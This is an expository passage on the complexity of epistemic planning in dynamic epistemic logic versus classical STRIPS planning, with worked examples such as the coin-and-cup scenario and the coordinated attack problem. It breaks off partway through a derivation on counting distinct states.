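# The Computational Complexity of Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning Compared with Classical Planning

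## Planning problems, possible worlds and epistemic actions

Epistemic planning is a branch of automated planning, the part of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Its goals may include what agents know as well as facts about the world. In an example from Bolander's *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), a father wants to fetch a birthday present from the post office, wrap it, and keep his daughter from learning that he has it. A planner that tracks only where things are cannot represent the last part of his goal, because it concerns what his daughter knows.

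Researchers usually formalise such problems in dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), a logic of knowledge, belief and their change. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a "quasi standard" in the area. Bolander and Andersen (2011) were among the first to use it for planning, and gave the approach its name in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*. DEL's extra expressive power makes planning harder. In classical planning, where one planner knows the full state and every action has one known outcome, an algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists, using a moderate amount of memory but perhaps a very long time. No algorithm can do this for epistemic planning in general.

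### Planning tasks

*The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026), the official guideline for the epistemic track of that year's International Planning Competition, defines a classical planning task as a triple (I, A, G). The initial state I is a set of atoms, or basic facts, such as "the present is at the post office"; any atom not in the set is false. A is a finite set of actions. Each action has a precondition, a formula that must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which make some atoms true and others false. G is the goal formula. A plan, or solution, is a finite sequence of actions from A, each applicable when its turn comes, after which G holds. If the father has no secret to keep, a four-step plan is enough: go to the post office, pick up the present, go home, and wrap it.

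The plan existence problem is the yes-or-no question of whether a given planning task has a plan. Complexity theorists prefer it to the problem of producing a plan because their standard classes consist of yes-or-no questions. Little is lost, since a planner that either outputs a plan or correctly reports that there is none also settles whether a plan exists.

Planning researchers measure complexity against the size of the compact description, (I, A, G), because planners are not given the full graph of states. With n parcels, each of which may be at the post office or at home, there are at least 2ⁿ possible states, although the list of actions barely grows and the father can still bring the parcels home one at a time. If the whole graph were available, ordinary path search could find a plan in time linear in the size of the graph. Bolander points out that planning can therefore come out as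 tractable in some work in temporal epistemic logic that takes the full graph as input, even though basic classical planning, a much less expressive formalism, is intractable by the usual measure.

### Possible worlds

Logicians represent what people know by replacing the single state with a collection of possible worlds. Suppose Anne has shaken a coin in a cup and put the cup upside down on the table. Neither she nor Bob knows which side of the coin is up. There are two possible worlds, one with heads and one with tails, and Anne and Bob each consider both possible.

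A Kripke model (W, R, V) makes this precise. W is a non-empty set of worlds, which is finite in planning. R contains a relation Rᵢ for each agent i, which can be drawn as arrows labelled i. An arrow from w to v means that agent i would consider v possible if w were the actual world. V assigns to each world the set of atoms true in it. An epistemic state is a Kripke model with one world designated as the actual one. The coin's epistemic state has two worlds, h and t, and the atom "heads" is true only in h. Both agents have arrows from each world to itself and to the other. We take h to be the actual world.

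Truth of ordinary formulas at a world works as in propositional logic. The new clause is the one for knowledge:

- Kᵢφ ("agent i knows that φ") is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world v with w Rᵢ v.

On this account, an agent knows φ when φ is true in every world she considers possible. At h, Anne does not know that the coin shows heads, because one of her arrows leads to t. An agent knows *whether* φ when she knows φ or knows that φ is false, and here neither player knows whether the coin shows heads. The definition also applies when φ is itself about knowledge, so the same two worlds are enough to work out what the players know about each other's knowledge. Anne does not know whether the coin shows heads at either h or t, so Bob knows that she doesn't know, and she knows that he knows this.

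The nesting depth of such statements will matter more than almost any other property they have. The modal depth of a formula is 0 for an atom; negation leaves it unchanged, a conjunction takes the larger depth of its two parts, and each K in front adds 1. "The coin shows heads" has depth 0, "Anne knows that the coin shows heads" has depth 1, and "Bob knows that Anne does not know that the coin shows heads" has depth 2. Formulas of depth 0 are called propositional. Evaluating a formula of depth d may require following arrows d steps away from the starting world.

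Nothing so far guarantees that Kᵢ deserves the name of knowledge. That depends on the shape of the arrows, and Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, lists the correspondences:

- If every world has an arrow to itself (reflexivity), whatever the agent knows is true.
- If two arrows in a row always have a direct arrow as a shortcut (transitivity), the agent knows what she knows. Philosophers call this positive introspection.
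- If any two worlds that the agent considers possible from a third have arrows to each other (the Euclidean property), she also knows what she does not know, which is negative introspection.

A relation with all three properties is an equivalence relation. It divides the worlds into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart worlds in the same group. S5 is the logic of knowledge in which every agent's relation is an equivalence relation. The initial state in the coin example is an S5 state.

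S5 cannot represent false beliefs. *DEL-based epistemic planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020), the main reference for the definitions in this field, gives a short argument for this. If Anne believes φ but φ is false, then φ holds at every world she considers possible and fails at the actual world. She therefore does not consider the actual world possible, so her relation is not reflexive. Planning with false beliefs, which includes planning a surprise, thus requires giving up equivalence relations. The literature mostly uses the letter K for both knowledge and belief, and imposes no condition on the accessibility relations unless a theorem needs one.

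### Epistemic actions and the product update

Actions change facts and what agents know, and the change in knowledge often differs between agents. In 1998, Baltag, Moss and Solecki proposed describing actions with the same kind of graph used for states. An event model (E, Q, pre, post) has a finite set E of events that might be happening and, for each agent i, a relation Qᵢ that links each event to the events i considers possible when it occurs. Each event e has a precondition pre(e), a formula that must be true in a world for e to occur there. Its postconditions are assignments of the form p := φ, which give the atom p the truth value that φ had just before the event; atoms without an assignment keep their value. An epistemic action is an event model with one event designated as the one that really occurs. The action is applicable in an epistemic state if the precondition of this event holds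 in the actual world.

The product update computes the next epistemic state. It pairs every world with every event that can occur in it:

- New worlds: W′ = {(w, e) : w ∈ W, e ∈ E, and pre(e) is true at w}.
- New relations: (w, e) R′ᵢ (v, f) exactly when w Rᵢ v and e Qᵢ f.
- New facts: an atom p is true at (w, e) exactly when the formula that post(e) assigns to p was true at w.

The new actual world is the pair of the old actual world and the actual event. By the middle rule, an agent confuses two outcomes only if she could not tell the old worlds apart and cannot tell the events apart, so she never confuses the outcomes of worlds she could already distinguish. By the first rule, updating a state with |W| worlds by an action with |E| events produces at most |W| × |E| worlds, and this number can multiply again with each further update.

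The coin example illustrates the rules. It comes, including the two ways of looking, from *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change* (van Ditmarsch and Kooi, 2008).

Let Anne first lift the cup and look while Bob watches her without seeing the coin. The event model has two events, "Anne sees heads", with precondition heads, and "Anne sees tails", with precondition tails. Neither has a postcondition, since looking does not turn the coin. Anne can tell the two events apart, so she has only an arrow from each event to itself; Bob cannot, so his arrows run everywhere. Two worlds and two events make four pairs, but Anne cannot see heads in the tails world or tails in the heads world. Two pairs survive:

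- (h, sees heads), the actual world;
- (t, sees tails).

Bob's arrows still connect the two worlds, because he could not tell the worlds apart before and cannot tell the events apart now. Anne's arrows between them are gone, so she knows that the coin shows heads. Bob does not, but he knows that she knows which side is up, because that is true in both worlds. The state has as many worlds as before and is still an S5 state. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2018) uses a similar coin example to introduce semi-private announcements, in which everyone can see that somebody learns something but only some can see what.

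Now let Anne look in secret instead, starting again from the two original worlds. The actual event is "Anne sees heads", with precondition heads. The other event is "nothing happens", which can occur in any world and changes nothing. Anne knows which of them is taking place. Bob, when Anne looks, is sure that nothing is happening, so his only arrow from "Anne sees heads" leads to "nothing happens", and his only arrow from there is a loop. Of the four pairs, only (t, sees heads) fails its precondition. Three worlds remain:

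| World | Side up | Worlds that Anne considers possible | Worlds that Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (h, sees heads), actual | heads | itself only | (h, nothing) and (t, nothing) |
| (h, nothing) | heads | (h, nothing) and (t, nothing) | (h, nothing) and (t, nothing) |
| (t, nothing) | tails | (h, nothing) and (t, nothing) | (h, nothing) and (t, nothing) |

The lower two rows are an unchanged copy of the situation before Anne looked, and they contain the only worlds Bob considers possible. Anne is ignorant in both, so at the actual world Bob falsely believes that she does not know which side is up. Bob also has no arrow from the actual world back to itself, so the state is no longer an S5 state. The model needs the third world to represent the difference between what happened and what Bob thinks happened, because (h, sees heads) and (h, nothing) have the same side of the coin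 up but differ in what Anne knows.

### When two epistemic states amount to the same thing

An update can leave redundant worlds in a model. Suppose that after Anne's secret look somebody lifts the cup and both players see heads. This action has a single event with precondition heads, and it deletes (t, nothing). Two heads worlds remain, and every arrow from either of them, Anne's or Bob's, ends in a heads world, so no formula can distinguish the two. They are linked by a bisimulation, which is a matching between the worlds of two Kripke models, or of one model and itself, with three properties. The same atoms are true in matched worlds; if the first world has an arrow for some agent, the second has an arrow for the same agent to a world that matches the first arrow's target; and the same holds with the two worlds swapped. Two finite epistemic states satisfy exactly the same formulas if and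 only if a bisimulation links their actual worlds. Merging all worlds that match each other gives the bisimulation contraction, which *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions* (Bolander and Burigana, 2024) describes as a minimal model equivalent to the original. Here the two heads worlds contract to one, in which both players know that the coin shows heads, know that they both know it, and so on. Contracting the earlier model, with the three worlds of the secret look, removes nothing.

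Contraction is safe during planning because applying the same action to two bisimilar states produces bisimilar states. A planner can therefore contract after every step without losing or gaining any plan, and many do. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) also uses a weaker relation, depth-b bisimulation, which follows arrows for at most b steps and guarantees agreement only on formulas of modal depth up to b. If the conditions in an action have modal depth d, with d at most b, two states that agree up to depth b before the action are guaranteed to agree only up to depth b − d after it.

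### Epistemic planning tasks and the classes T(m, n)

An epistemic planning task has the same structure as a classical one. It consists of an initial epistemic state, a finite set of epistemic actions and a goal formula, which may now contain K. A plan is a finite sequence of these actions, each applicable when it is reached, whose successive product updates end in a state where the goal is true. This definition treats the planner as an outside observer who knows which world is the actual one. To model planning by one of the agents, Burigana and Fabiano designate all the worlds that the agent considers possible and count a formula as true only if it holds in each of them.

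In a small example from Bolander and colleagues, the only actions are announcements. Anne has an even number and Bill an odd one, both between 0 and N, and both players know that the numbers are consecutive. They may say only "I know your number" or "I don't know your number", and the goal is for each to know the other's number. If N = 6, there are six possible pairs, and when Anne has 2 and Bill has 1, a plan of length two reaches the goal. Anne first says that she does not know Bill's number. This rules out 0 and 6 for her, since she would know his number if she had either, and leaves four pairs. Bill then says that he knows Anne's number, which rules out 3 for him, since he could not then tell whether she had 2 or 4. The two remaining pairs are 2 with 1 and 4 with 5, and each player can tell them apart. If N = 2 and the players have the same numbers as before, no plan exists. Bill cannot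 tell whether Anne has 0 or 2, Anne knows his number in either case, and nothing they can truthfully say changes the epistemic state.

Bolander and colleagues classify planning tasks by the modal depth of the conditions in their actions. The class T(m, n) contains the tasks whose preconditions all have depth at most m and whose postconditions all have depth at most n. When n = −1, there are no postconditions, so actions can change what agents know but not the facts. The classes are cumulative, so a task in T(0, 0) also belongs to T(1, 1). The depth of the goal does not affect the classification. Both of Anne's ways of looking under the cup are in the smallest class, T(0, −1), and the number puzzle is in T(1, −1).

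The standard example for T(0, 0) is a messenger problem. General a has decided to attack at dawn and sends a messenger through enemy country to tell general b. In one event, the messenger reaches b; its precondition is that a will attack and the messenger is with a. In the other, which can always occur, the enemy captures the messenger, so he is with neither general. General b can tell the two events apart, but general a cannot. Both preconditions concern only plain facts, and the events change only the messenger's location.

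An action that needs T(1, 1) is easy to construct. Suppose Anne can throw a switch only if she knows which side of the coin is up, which is a precondition of depth 1. The postcondition is lamp := "Bob knows that the coin shows heads", also of depth 1, so the lamp comes on if Bob knows this and stays off otherwise. The example is artificial, but the formalism permits it. The action copies a fact about what Bob knows into an ordinary atom, which later actions can test without using K.

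T(2, −1) contains announcements about what one person thinks another knows. After Anne's secret look, Bob might declare that he is sure she does not know which side is up. The action has one event, which everybody observes. Its precondition, "Bob knows that Anne does not know whether the coin shows heads" (with K standing for belief), has depth 2, and it has no postcondition. Bob is sincere but mistaken, and Anne already knew what he thought. The precondition holds in all three worlds, so the update deletes none of them.

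### Measuring difficulty

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by the worst-case time or memory needed to solve them, as a function of the input size n. P contains the problems solvable in time polynomial in n, and "tractable" usually means membership in P. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE allows polynomial memory and any amount of time. EXPTIME and EXPSPACE allow time and memory, respectively, of the order of 2 to the power of a polynomial in n. Each class contains the ones before it. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME because a machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many configurations, and if it ran for longer it would repeat one and never halt.

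The k-fold exponential classes, k-EXPTIME, come above these, and their time bound is a tower of k exponentials. For n = 10, 2ⁿ is 1,024, while 2^(2ⁿ) has 309 digits. A problem is non-elementary if the height of the tower must grow with the input. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly on every input, even with unlimited time and memory.

A problem is hard for a complexity class if a polynomial-time algorithm can translate every problem in the class into it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. The class determines what a hardness result proves about tractability.

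| Result about a problem | Does it rule out a polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|
| NP-hard | Only if P differs from NP |
| PSPACE-hard | Only if P differs from PSPACE |
| EXPTIME-hard, EXPSPACE-hard, k-EXPTIME-hard | Yes, outright |
| Non-elementary | Yes, and it rules out every fixed tower of exponentials as well |
| Undecidable | Yes, and it rules out every algorithm that always halts with the right answer |

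The line between the second and third rows comes from the time hierarchy theorem, which proves that EXPTIME contains problems outside P. Nobody has proved the same for NP or PSPACE, so calling NP-hard or PSPACE-hard problems intractable means assuming that P differs from the class in question. The assumption is weaker for PSPACE. Since PSPACE contains NP, P could equal NP and still differ from PSPACE, but if P equals PSPACE, it also equals every class between them, including NP. PSPACE-hardness is therefore better evidence of intractability than NP-hardness, and classical planning is PSPACE-hard.

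Undecidability in planning affects only the ability to establish that no plan exists. If a plan exists, a breadth-first search that tries all sequences of one action, then all sequences of two, and so on will eventually find it, so the problem is always at least semi-decidable, as Bolander and Andersen note. If no plan exists, the search needs a bound on plan length in order to stop. A classical task with n atoms has only 2ⁿ states, and a shortest plan never visits one twice, so the search can stop after trying every sequence of up to 2ⁿ − 1 actions. For a class of epistemic tasks with an undecidable plan existence problem, no computable function of task size bounds the length of a shortest plan.

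## Classical planning and planning under uncertainty before 2011

Classical planning has a computable bound on plan length because each task has only finitely many states. The standard language for describing these tasks is STRIPS, named after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver of 1971. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, worked out how hard planning is when a STRIPS task lists all its atoms and actions explicitly. Preconditions and goals list atoms that must be true and atoms that must be false. An action's effect lists the atoms to add to the state and the atoms to delete. For example, the action that moves block C from block A to the table requires that C is on A and that nothing is on C. It adds "C is on the table" and "nothing is on A", and it deletes "C is on A".

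A planning task with p atoms has at most 2ᵖ states, or 1,048,576 for 20 atoms. Bolander and colleagues describe plan existence as a reachability problem on a finite graph, where a plan exists if a path of actions leads from the initial state to one that satisfies the goal. In block-stacking tasks, this graph soon becomes far larger than the task description as blocks are added. Bylander's encoding of b blocks uses b² + b atoms and b³ − b² actions, so ten blocks need 110 atoms and 900 actions. The 110 atoms have about 10³³ combinations of truth values, of which only about 59 million are possible arrangements of the ten blocks.

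### Why classical planning is PSPACE-complete

Bylander proved that the plan existence problem for propositional STRIPS is PSPACE-complete. To show that polynomial memory is enough, he used a search that repeatedly halves the plan. To decide whether some plan of at most N steps leads from state S to state T, the algorithm tries every state M as a possible midpoint and checks whether M can be reached from S, and T from M, in at most N/2 steps each. It checks each half the same way. When N reaches 1, it only has to check whether S equals T or a single action turns S into T.

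A shortest plan has fewer than 2ᵖ steps, so p rounds of halving are enough, and the algorithm has to store only about one midpoint per round. For 20 atoms, this means 20 midpoints of 20 bits each. The algorithm saves memory but can take far more time, since the recursion may make as many as 2⁴²⁰ one-step checks, whereas breadth-first search would visit at most 1,048,576 states. The procedure is impractical, but it establishes membership in PSPACE.

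The other half of the proof translates computations into planning tasks. It starts with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, whose tape has a polynomial number of squares. Bylander's atoms record the symbol in each square, the machine's internal state and the position of its head. Three actions reproduce one step of the machine at a given square. The first combines the position, internal state and symbol into a single atom, the second replaces the symbol, and the third moves the head. The goal is an atom meaning that the machine has accepted its input, and a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts. The number of atoms and actions is polynomial in the length of the tape, so the plan existence problem is PSPACE-hard.

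No action in this translation has more than two preconditions or two effects, and all the preconditions are positive, so planning stays PSPACE-complete even under these restrictions. If actions cannot delete atoms, atoms only accumulate, a plan needs at most p useful steps, and the problem becomes NP-complete. It is still hard because making one atom true can permanently block an action that requires it to be false. If preconditions and goals must be positive as well, adding an atom never blocks an action or a goal, so a planner can apply every available action until no new atom appears, which takes polynomial time.

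Bylander left open the complexity of planning when actions have one effect and a small fixed number of preconditions, and he guessed that such tasks would be easier than PSPACE. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jonsson and others refuted this in 2014 by showing that two preconditions suffice for PSPACE-completeness. The case of one precondition and one effect is NP-hard, but nobody has shown whether it belongs to NP. Edelkamp and colleagues searched for tasks of this kind whose shortest plans are as long as possible. With six atoms (64 states), the longest shortest plan has 39 actions, and a solver took about two weeks to prove that no task of this size needs more.

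Shortest plans in ordinary STRIPS can be exponentially long, as the Towers of Hanoi puzzle shows. It has three pegs and d discs of different sizes, all stacked on the first peg. The player must transfer the stack to the third peg, moving one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. An encoding with an atom for each pair of disc and peg needs only 3d atoms and 6d actions. Let L(d) be the length of the shortest plan. Before the largest disc can move, the other d − 1 discs must all be on one other peg, which takes at least L(d − 1) moves. After the largest disc's last move, the others must be moved on top of it, which takes at least L(d − 1) more. A plan that moves the largest disc only once can achieve this minimum, so L(d) = 2L(d − 1) + 1. Since L(1) = 1, L(d) = 2ᵈ − 1. With 20 discs, there are 60 atoms and 120 actions, and the shortest plan has 1,048,575 moves.

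No planner can write out such a plan in polynomial time, although the puzzle always has a solution and deciding whether one exists is therefore trivial. The usual argument for membership in NP also fails when plans are long, because reading a proposed plan may take exponential time. Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, point out that classical planning is only NP-complete when plans are limited to polynomial length.

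### Why planners often succeed anyway

PSPACE-completeness describes the hardest tasks that STRIPS can express, and many practical tasks are much easier. In the blocks world, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, using at most two moves per block. Bylander showed that a slightly modified version of this domain belongs to one of his polynomial-time classes. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, however, so the difficulty of a domain can depend on whether the plan must be as short as possible.

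Classical states also take little memory and computation. A state in the ten-block example fits into 14 bytes, so 100 million of them take up 1.4 gigabytes. Checking a precondition means reading a few bits, and applying an action means changing a few. A planner can therefore generate a very large number of states while it searches for the goal.

A planner can decide which state to explore next by using a heuristic, which estimates the distance to the goal. One of the most successful heuristics comes from solving a relaxed problem in which actions add atoms but never delete any. In the task of fetching the birthday present, the father starts at home and has to end there with the present wrapped. Without deletions, he is still at home after going to the post office, so the relaxed plan has only three steps, which are going to the post office, picking up the present and wrapping it. The real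 plan has a fourth step, going home. The planner can compute such estimates automatically because a relaxed task with positive preconditions is one of Bylander's polynomial cases. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is still NP-hard, so many planners use any reasonably short one. The method is much less helpful for epistemic planning, since an epistemic state can grow even if no action deletes an atom.

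The Fast Forward (FF) planner introduced a heuristic of this kind in 2000. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) recovered 29 planners that had competed in the International Planning Competition between 1998 and 2023 and ran them all on the same modern machines, using tasks from 42 domains. Each planner had 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per task.

| Planner | Competition year | Tasks solved |
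|---|---|---|
| BlackBox2 | 1998 | 42 |
| FF | 2000 | 537 |
| LAMA, first version | 2008 | 644 |
| LAMA, second version | 2011 | 781 |
| Levitron | 2023 | 953 |

Faster hardware cannot explain these differences, because every planner ran on the same processors. LAMA uses the FF heuristic together with landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. No method is best in every domain. In one domain from 2008, a planner from 2000 solves all 30 tasks, while almost all the others, including most of those from 2023, solve 20 or fewer.

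The 2023 competition used seven new domains, including Rubik's Cube and the mapping of quantum circuits onto hardware. In *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024) report that Ragnarok, the winner of the track for optimal plans, solved 77 tasks within limits of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. A plain search without a heuristic solved 50, beating 11 of the 22 entrants, though most of those 11 could not handle the kind of action that Rubik's Cube requires. Evidently, a good part of the success comes from how little time and memory each state takes to process. In the track that rewarded finding any plan quickly, the organisers ran the 2011 version of LAMA as a baseline. Fišer and Pommerening (2023), in *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*, give its score as 40.28 points, just ahead of the winning entrant's 40.25.

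Success still depends on the domain and on requirements such as optimality. Taitler and colleagues note that the quantum-circuit tasks seem relatively easy to solve but hard to solve optimally. In Labyrinth, where a robot must escape from a maze that changes between its moves, 12 of the 22 entrants in the optimal track solved only one task each. The competition results show that planners can solve many structured tasks, which is consistent with the worst case remaining intractable.

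### When the planner does not know the state

In Bolander's extension of the birthday example, there are two local post offices, and the father does not know which has the present. The task is no longer classical, because he does not know the initial state. He can represent his situation as a belief state, the set of all classical states he considers possible, which here has two members. A belief state is essentially a single-agent S5 Kripke model. Two worlds in it that agree on all atoms are bisimilar, so after contraction it has at most 2ᵖ worlds.

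Conformant planning is one way to deal with the uncertainty. It looks for a fixed sequence of actions that works in every possible case, without relying on any observation. The father could go to the first post office and collect the present if it is there, do the same at the second, and then go home and wrap it. After the first visit, his belief state still has two members, one in which he has the present and one in which it is at the other office. After the second, he has it in both, so the plan works even if he never checks which visit succeeded.

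The planner now searches a graph of belief states. Each of the 2ᵖ classical states may or may not be in a belief state, so there are 2^(2ᵖ) belief states. For 20 atoms, this number has 315,653 digits. Haslum and Jonsson proved that conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete if actions may have several possible outcomes, without probabilities, and effects that depend on the current state. The algorithm behind the upper bound resembles the one for classical planning. It guesses one action at a time and stores only the current belief state and a step counter, which both fit into exponential memory. By a standard theorem, a deterministic algorithm also needs only exponential memory.

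Haslum and Jonsson proved the lower bound by translating regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings, into planning problems. Deciding whether a pattern matches every string over its alphabet is EXPSPACE-complete if patterns can include abbreviations such as "this pattern repeated 1,000 times". In the translation, each letter becomes an action, and the belief state contains all the states that a machine reading the string might be in. A conformant plan spells a string that the machine is certain to reject, so a plan exists exactly when some string does not match the pattern.

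*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen 2004) gave a more direct proof, which also shows where the extra power comes from. The planning task has to simulate a Turing machine with an exponentially long tape, and Bylander's method would need atoms for every square. Rintanen instead records the contents of a single "watched" square. The planner does not know which square is watched, so the initial belief state contains one possible world for each square. Twenty atoms are enough to store the address of any of a million squares. Every action in the plan assumes a particular symbol under the machine's head. If that symbol is wrong, the action's precondition fails in the world where that square is watched, and the plan is invalid. Because the plan must succeed in every possible world, it has to treat the whole tape correctly, although each world records only one square. The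 proof needs uncertainty only about the initial state, not about the outcomes of actions.

The higher complexity depends on effects that vary with the current state. Haslum and Jonsson found that conformant planning is again PSPACE-complete if all actions are deterministic and have the same effects wherever they apply, however little the planner knows initially. A sequence of such actions sets the same atoms to the same values in every possible world, so the planner can keep a short list of these values instead of storing the belief state world by world.

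### When the planner can observe some of the facts

If the father can look around at the first post office, he can make his next step depend on what he sees. Plans then branch and may contain loops, such as throwing a die until it shows a six. Rintanen requires that the goal remain reachable throughout execution, so that the plan succeeds with probability 1 if every outcome has some chance of occurring. He proved that planning with partial observability and nondeterministic actions is 2-EXPTIME-complete under these conditions.

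His results, together with earlier ones, give the exact complexity class for each combination of assumptions. In the table, the planner may start with several possible initial states, and each problem is complete for the class shown.

| What the planner can observe | Every action has one outcome | Actions may have several outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
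| Some of the atoms | EXPSPACE | 2-EXPTIME |

If the initial state is known and each action has only one outcome, there is no uncertainty, and all three rows of the first column become PSPACE. All the entries are for a single planner. Decentralised planning, in which several agents act on separate observations, is a different problem.

Two separate sources of difficulty explain the complexities in the table. The first is replacing states by sets of states, which makes the memory needed to store one of them exponentially larger and raises PSPACE to EXPSPACE. The second is uncertain outcomes that the planner can observe. The planner chooses each action, but the plan must handle every possible outcome, as in a game against an opponent. Complexity theorists model this with alternating Turing machines, in which some steps require only one continuation to succeed and others require all of them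 to. Such machines solve exactly the EXPTIME problems with polynomial memory and exactly the 2-EXPTIME problems with exponential memory. Observation lets the father solve more tasks, but it also gives the planner a larger class of plans to consider.

Some of these increases are proven. Conformant planning in general is harder than classical planning, whether or not P equals PSPACE, because PSPACE is strictly smaller than EXPSPACE. Planning with partial observability and uncertain outcomes is also harder than its fully observable counterpart, because EXPTIME is strictly smaller than 2-EXPTIME. But no one has proved that EXPSPACE and 2-EXPTIME differ.

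Every problem in the table is nevertheless decidable, because the graph has at most 2ᵖ or 2^(2ᵖ) nodes and an algorithm can in principle explore all of it and report that no plan exists. When the number of states is infinite, decidability is no longer guaranteed, even for one planner. For example, if the father assigns probabilities to the two post offices, he has infinitely many possible belief states, because he can divide 100 per cent between them in infinitely many ways. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that without observations, no algorithm can decide in general whether some plan succeeds with at least a given probability. A longer plan may always have a slightly higher chance of success, and there is no computable limit on the length of the plans that must be checked. If the plan must succeed with probability 1, the exact probabilities don't matter, and the planner can again use sets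 of possible states. Planning with numeric variables is also undecidable in general, but bounding the variables makes it decidable, as Taitler and colleagues note.

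## Why epistemic states grow and what an update costs

Planning for several agents can involve infinitely many states, even without probabilities or numeric variables. A STRIPS task with p atoms has only 2ᵖ states, but event models can add worlds to a Kripke model. With several agents, the number of atoms doesn't limit how many worlds can be added. A planner has to store these larger states and do more work to compute each one, and it may also have to search many more of them.

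### How updates add worlds

The product update pairs each world with each event whose precondition holds in that world. An action with two events that can always occur therefore doubles the number of worlds, and ten such actions turn 2 worlds into 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048.

The number of worlds left after contraction depends on whether the copies differ. If neither event changes any facts, and every agent considers each event possible when it occurs, each copy of a world matches the original. Contraction then reduces the 2,048 worlds to the initial 2.

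Now suppose Anne and Bob start with one hidden coin, and each action puts another coin under a cup without anyone seeing which side is up. After ten actions there are eleven coins and 2¹¹ = 2,048 worlds, one for each possible arrangement. Contraction cannot merge any of these worlds, because every two differ on at least one coin. A single planner who cannot see the coins would need a belief state of the same size, but this kind of growth stops at 2ᵖ worlds when there are p atoms.

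If agents have observed different things, two worlds can agree on all the facts and still differ in what the agents know. After Anne secretly looks at the coin, for example, two of the three worlds have heads up, but Anne knows this in only one of them. If she secretly looks again, the three worlds and two events make six pairs, and one is dropped because its precondition fails, which leaves five worlds. The two extra worlds both match the actual one, so contraction reduces the state to three worlds again, and nobody has learned anything from the second look. In other tasks, every repetition of an action creates knowledge that nobody had before.

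### The coordinated attack problem

Two generals, a and b, can defeat their enemy only by attacking at the same time, and neither will attack unless certain that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General a has decided to attack at dawn, but b does not know this yet.

Bolander and colleagues model the problem with two actions. In the first, which served earlier as the standard example for T(0, 0), a sends the messenger to b. In the second, its mirror image, b sends him back to confirm. These two actions are enough because their postconditions track the messenger's location, so the model does not need a new, more deeply nested message for each exchange.

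In the initial state there are two worlds, one where a has decided to attack and one where he has not. Only b confuses them. The messenger can reach b only if a will attack and the messenger is with a, so delivery is possible only in the actual world. Capture is possible in both. The first message therefore produces three worlds:

| World | Will a attack? | Where is the messenger? | Who confuses this world with the next one? |
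|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | yes | with b | a |
| 2 | yes | captured | b |
| 3 | no | captured | – |

General a cannot tell world 1 from world 2 because he does not know whether the messenger got through. General b cannot tell world 2 from world 3 because he would have heard nothing if the messenger had been captured. In the actual world, b now knows that a will attack. But a does not know that b knows, because a considers world 2 possible, and b does not know in world 2.

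To confirm the message, b sends the messenger back. He can get through only in world 1, because the enemy already holds him in worlds 2 and 3. The delivery event therefore copies one world and the capture event copies all three, so the new state has four worlds. General a now knows that b knows about the attack, but b does not know that a knows this.

Every further message adds one world in the same way. After n messages, the state is a chain of n + 2 worlds, and a will attack in all of them except the last. Bolander and Lequen (2022), in *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates*, point out that the generals then have shared knowledge to degree n. After three messages, for example, b knows that a knows that b knows that a will attack. Common knowledge of the plan to attack would require every such statement to be true, however deeply nested. But the last world is always reachable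 from the actual one by following arrows, so the plan never becomes common knowledge and the generals can never attack safely.

Contraction cannot shorten the chain. A bisimulation matches arrows one by one, so matching worlds must be equally far from a world where a will not attack. The only such world is the last one, and each world in the chain is a different number of arrows away from it. Each message therefore leads to a new state, and the state space is infinite. The task has only three atoms (whether a will attack, whether the messenger is with a, and whether he is with b), which allow 8 classical states and 256 belief states.

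An infinite state space can prevent a search from stopping. Suppose the goal is for the enemy to capture the messenger. No plan achieves this, because delivery is the actual event in both actions. A classical planner would soon run out of new states and report that there is no plan, but here every message produces a longer chain, so a breadth-first search runs forever. The problem can still be decidable, since another algorithm may not need to generate every state. Bolander and colleagues prove that a decision algorithm exists for all tasks with propositional conditions, including this one.

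Each action in this example adds only one world. Bolander and Lequen note that this growth is far below the worst case.

### Counting the distinct states

Infinitely many epistemic states may differ only in deeply nested knowledge. To count those that differ up to some depth, we can use depth-b bisimulation, which has a step-by-step definition:

- Two worlds match to depth 0 if the same atoms are true in them.
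- They match to depth b + 1 if the same atoms are true in them and, for every agent, each arrow from one world has a counterpart from the other, with targets that match to depth b.

After ten messages, the chain has 12 worlds, numbered here from 1 to 12. In worlds 2 to 11, a will attack and the enemy has the messenger, so these worlds all match to depth 0. Worlds 6 and 7 match to depth 4, because every world within four arrows of either has these same facts. They do not match to depth 5, because world 6 is five arrows from world 1, where the messenger is with one of the generals, and world 7 is six arrows from world 1. The shallowest formula that distinguishes worlds 6 and 7 therefore has depth 5.

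In *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, Bolander and colleagues use this definition to calculate how many different states there can be. Let N(b) be the number of states that differ at depth b or less, for p atoms and a agents. At depth 0, only the atoms count, so N(0) = 2ᵖ. A description to depth b + 1 specifies which atoms are true and, for each agent, which of the N(b) less detailed descriptions she considers possible. She may or may not consider each of them possible, so there are 2^N(b) combinations for one agent and 2^(a·N(b)) for all of them. Therefore

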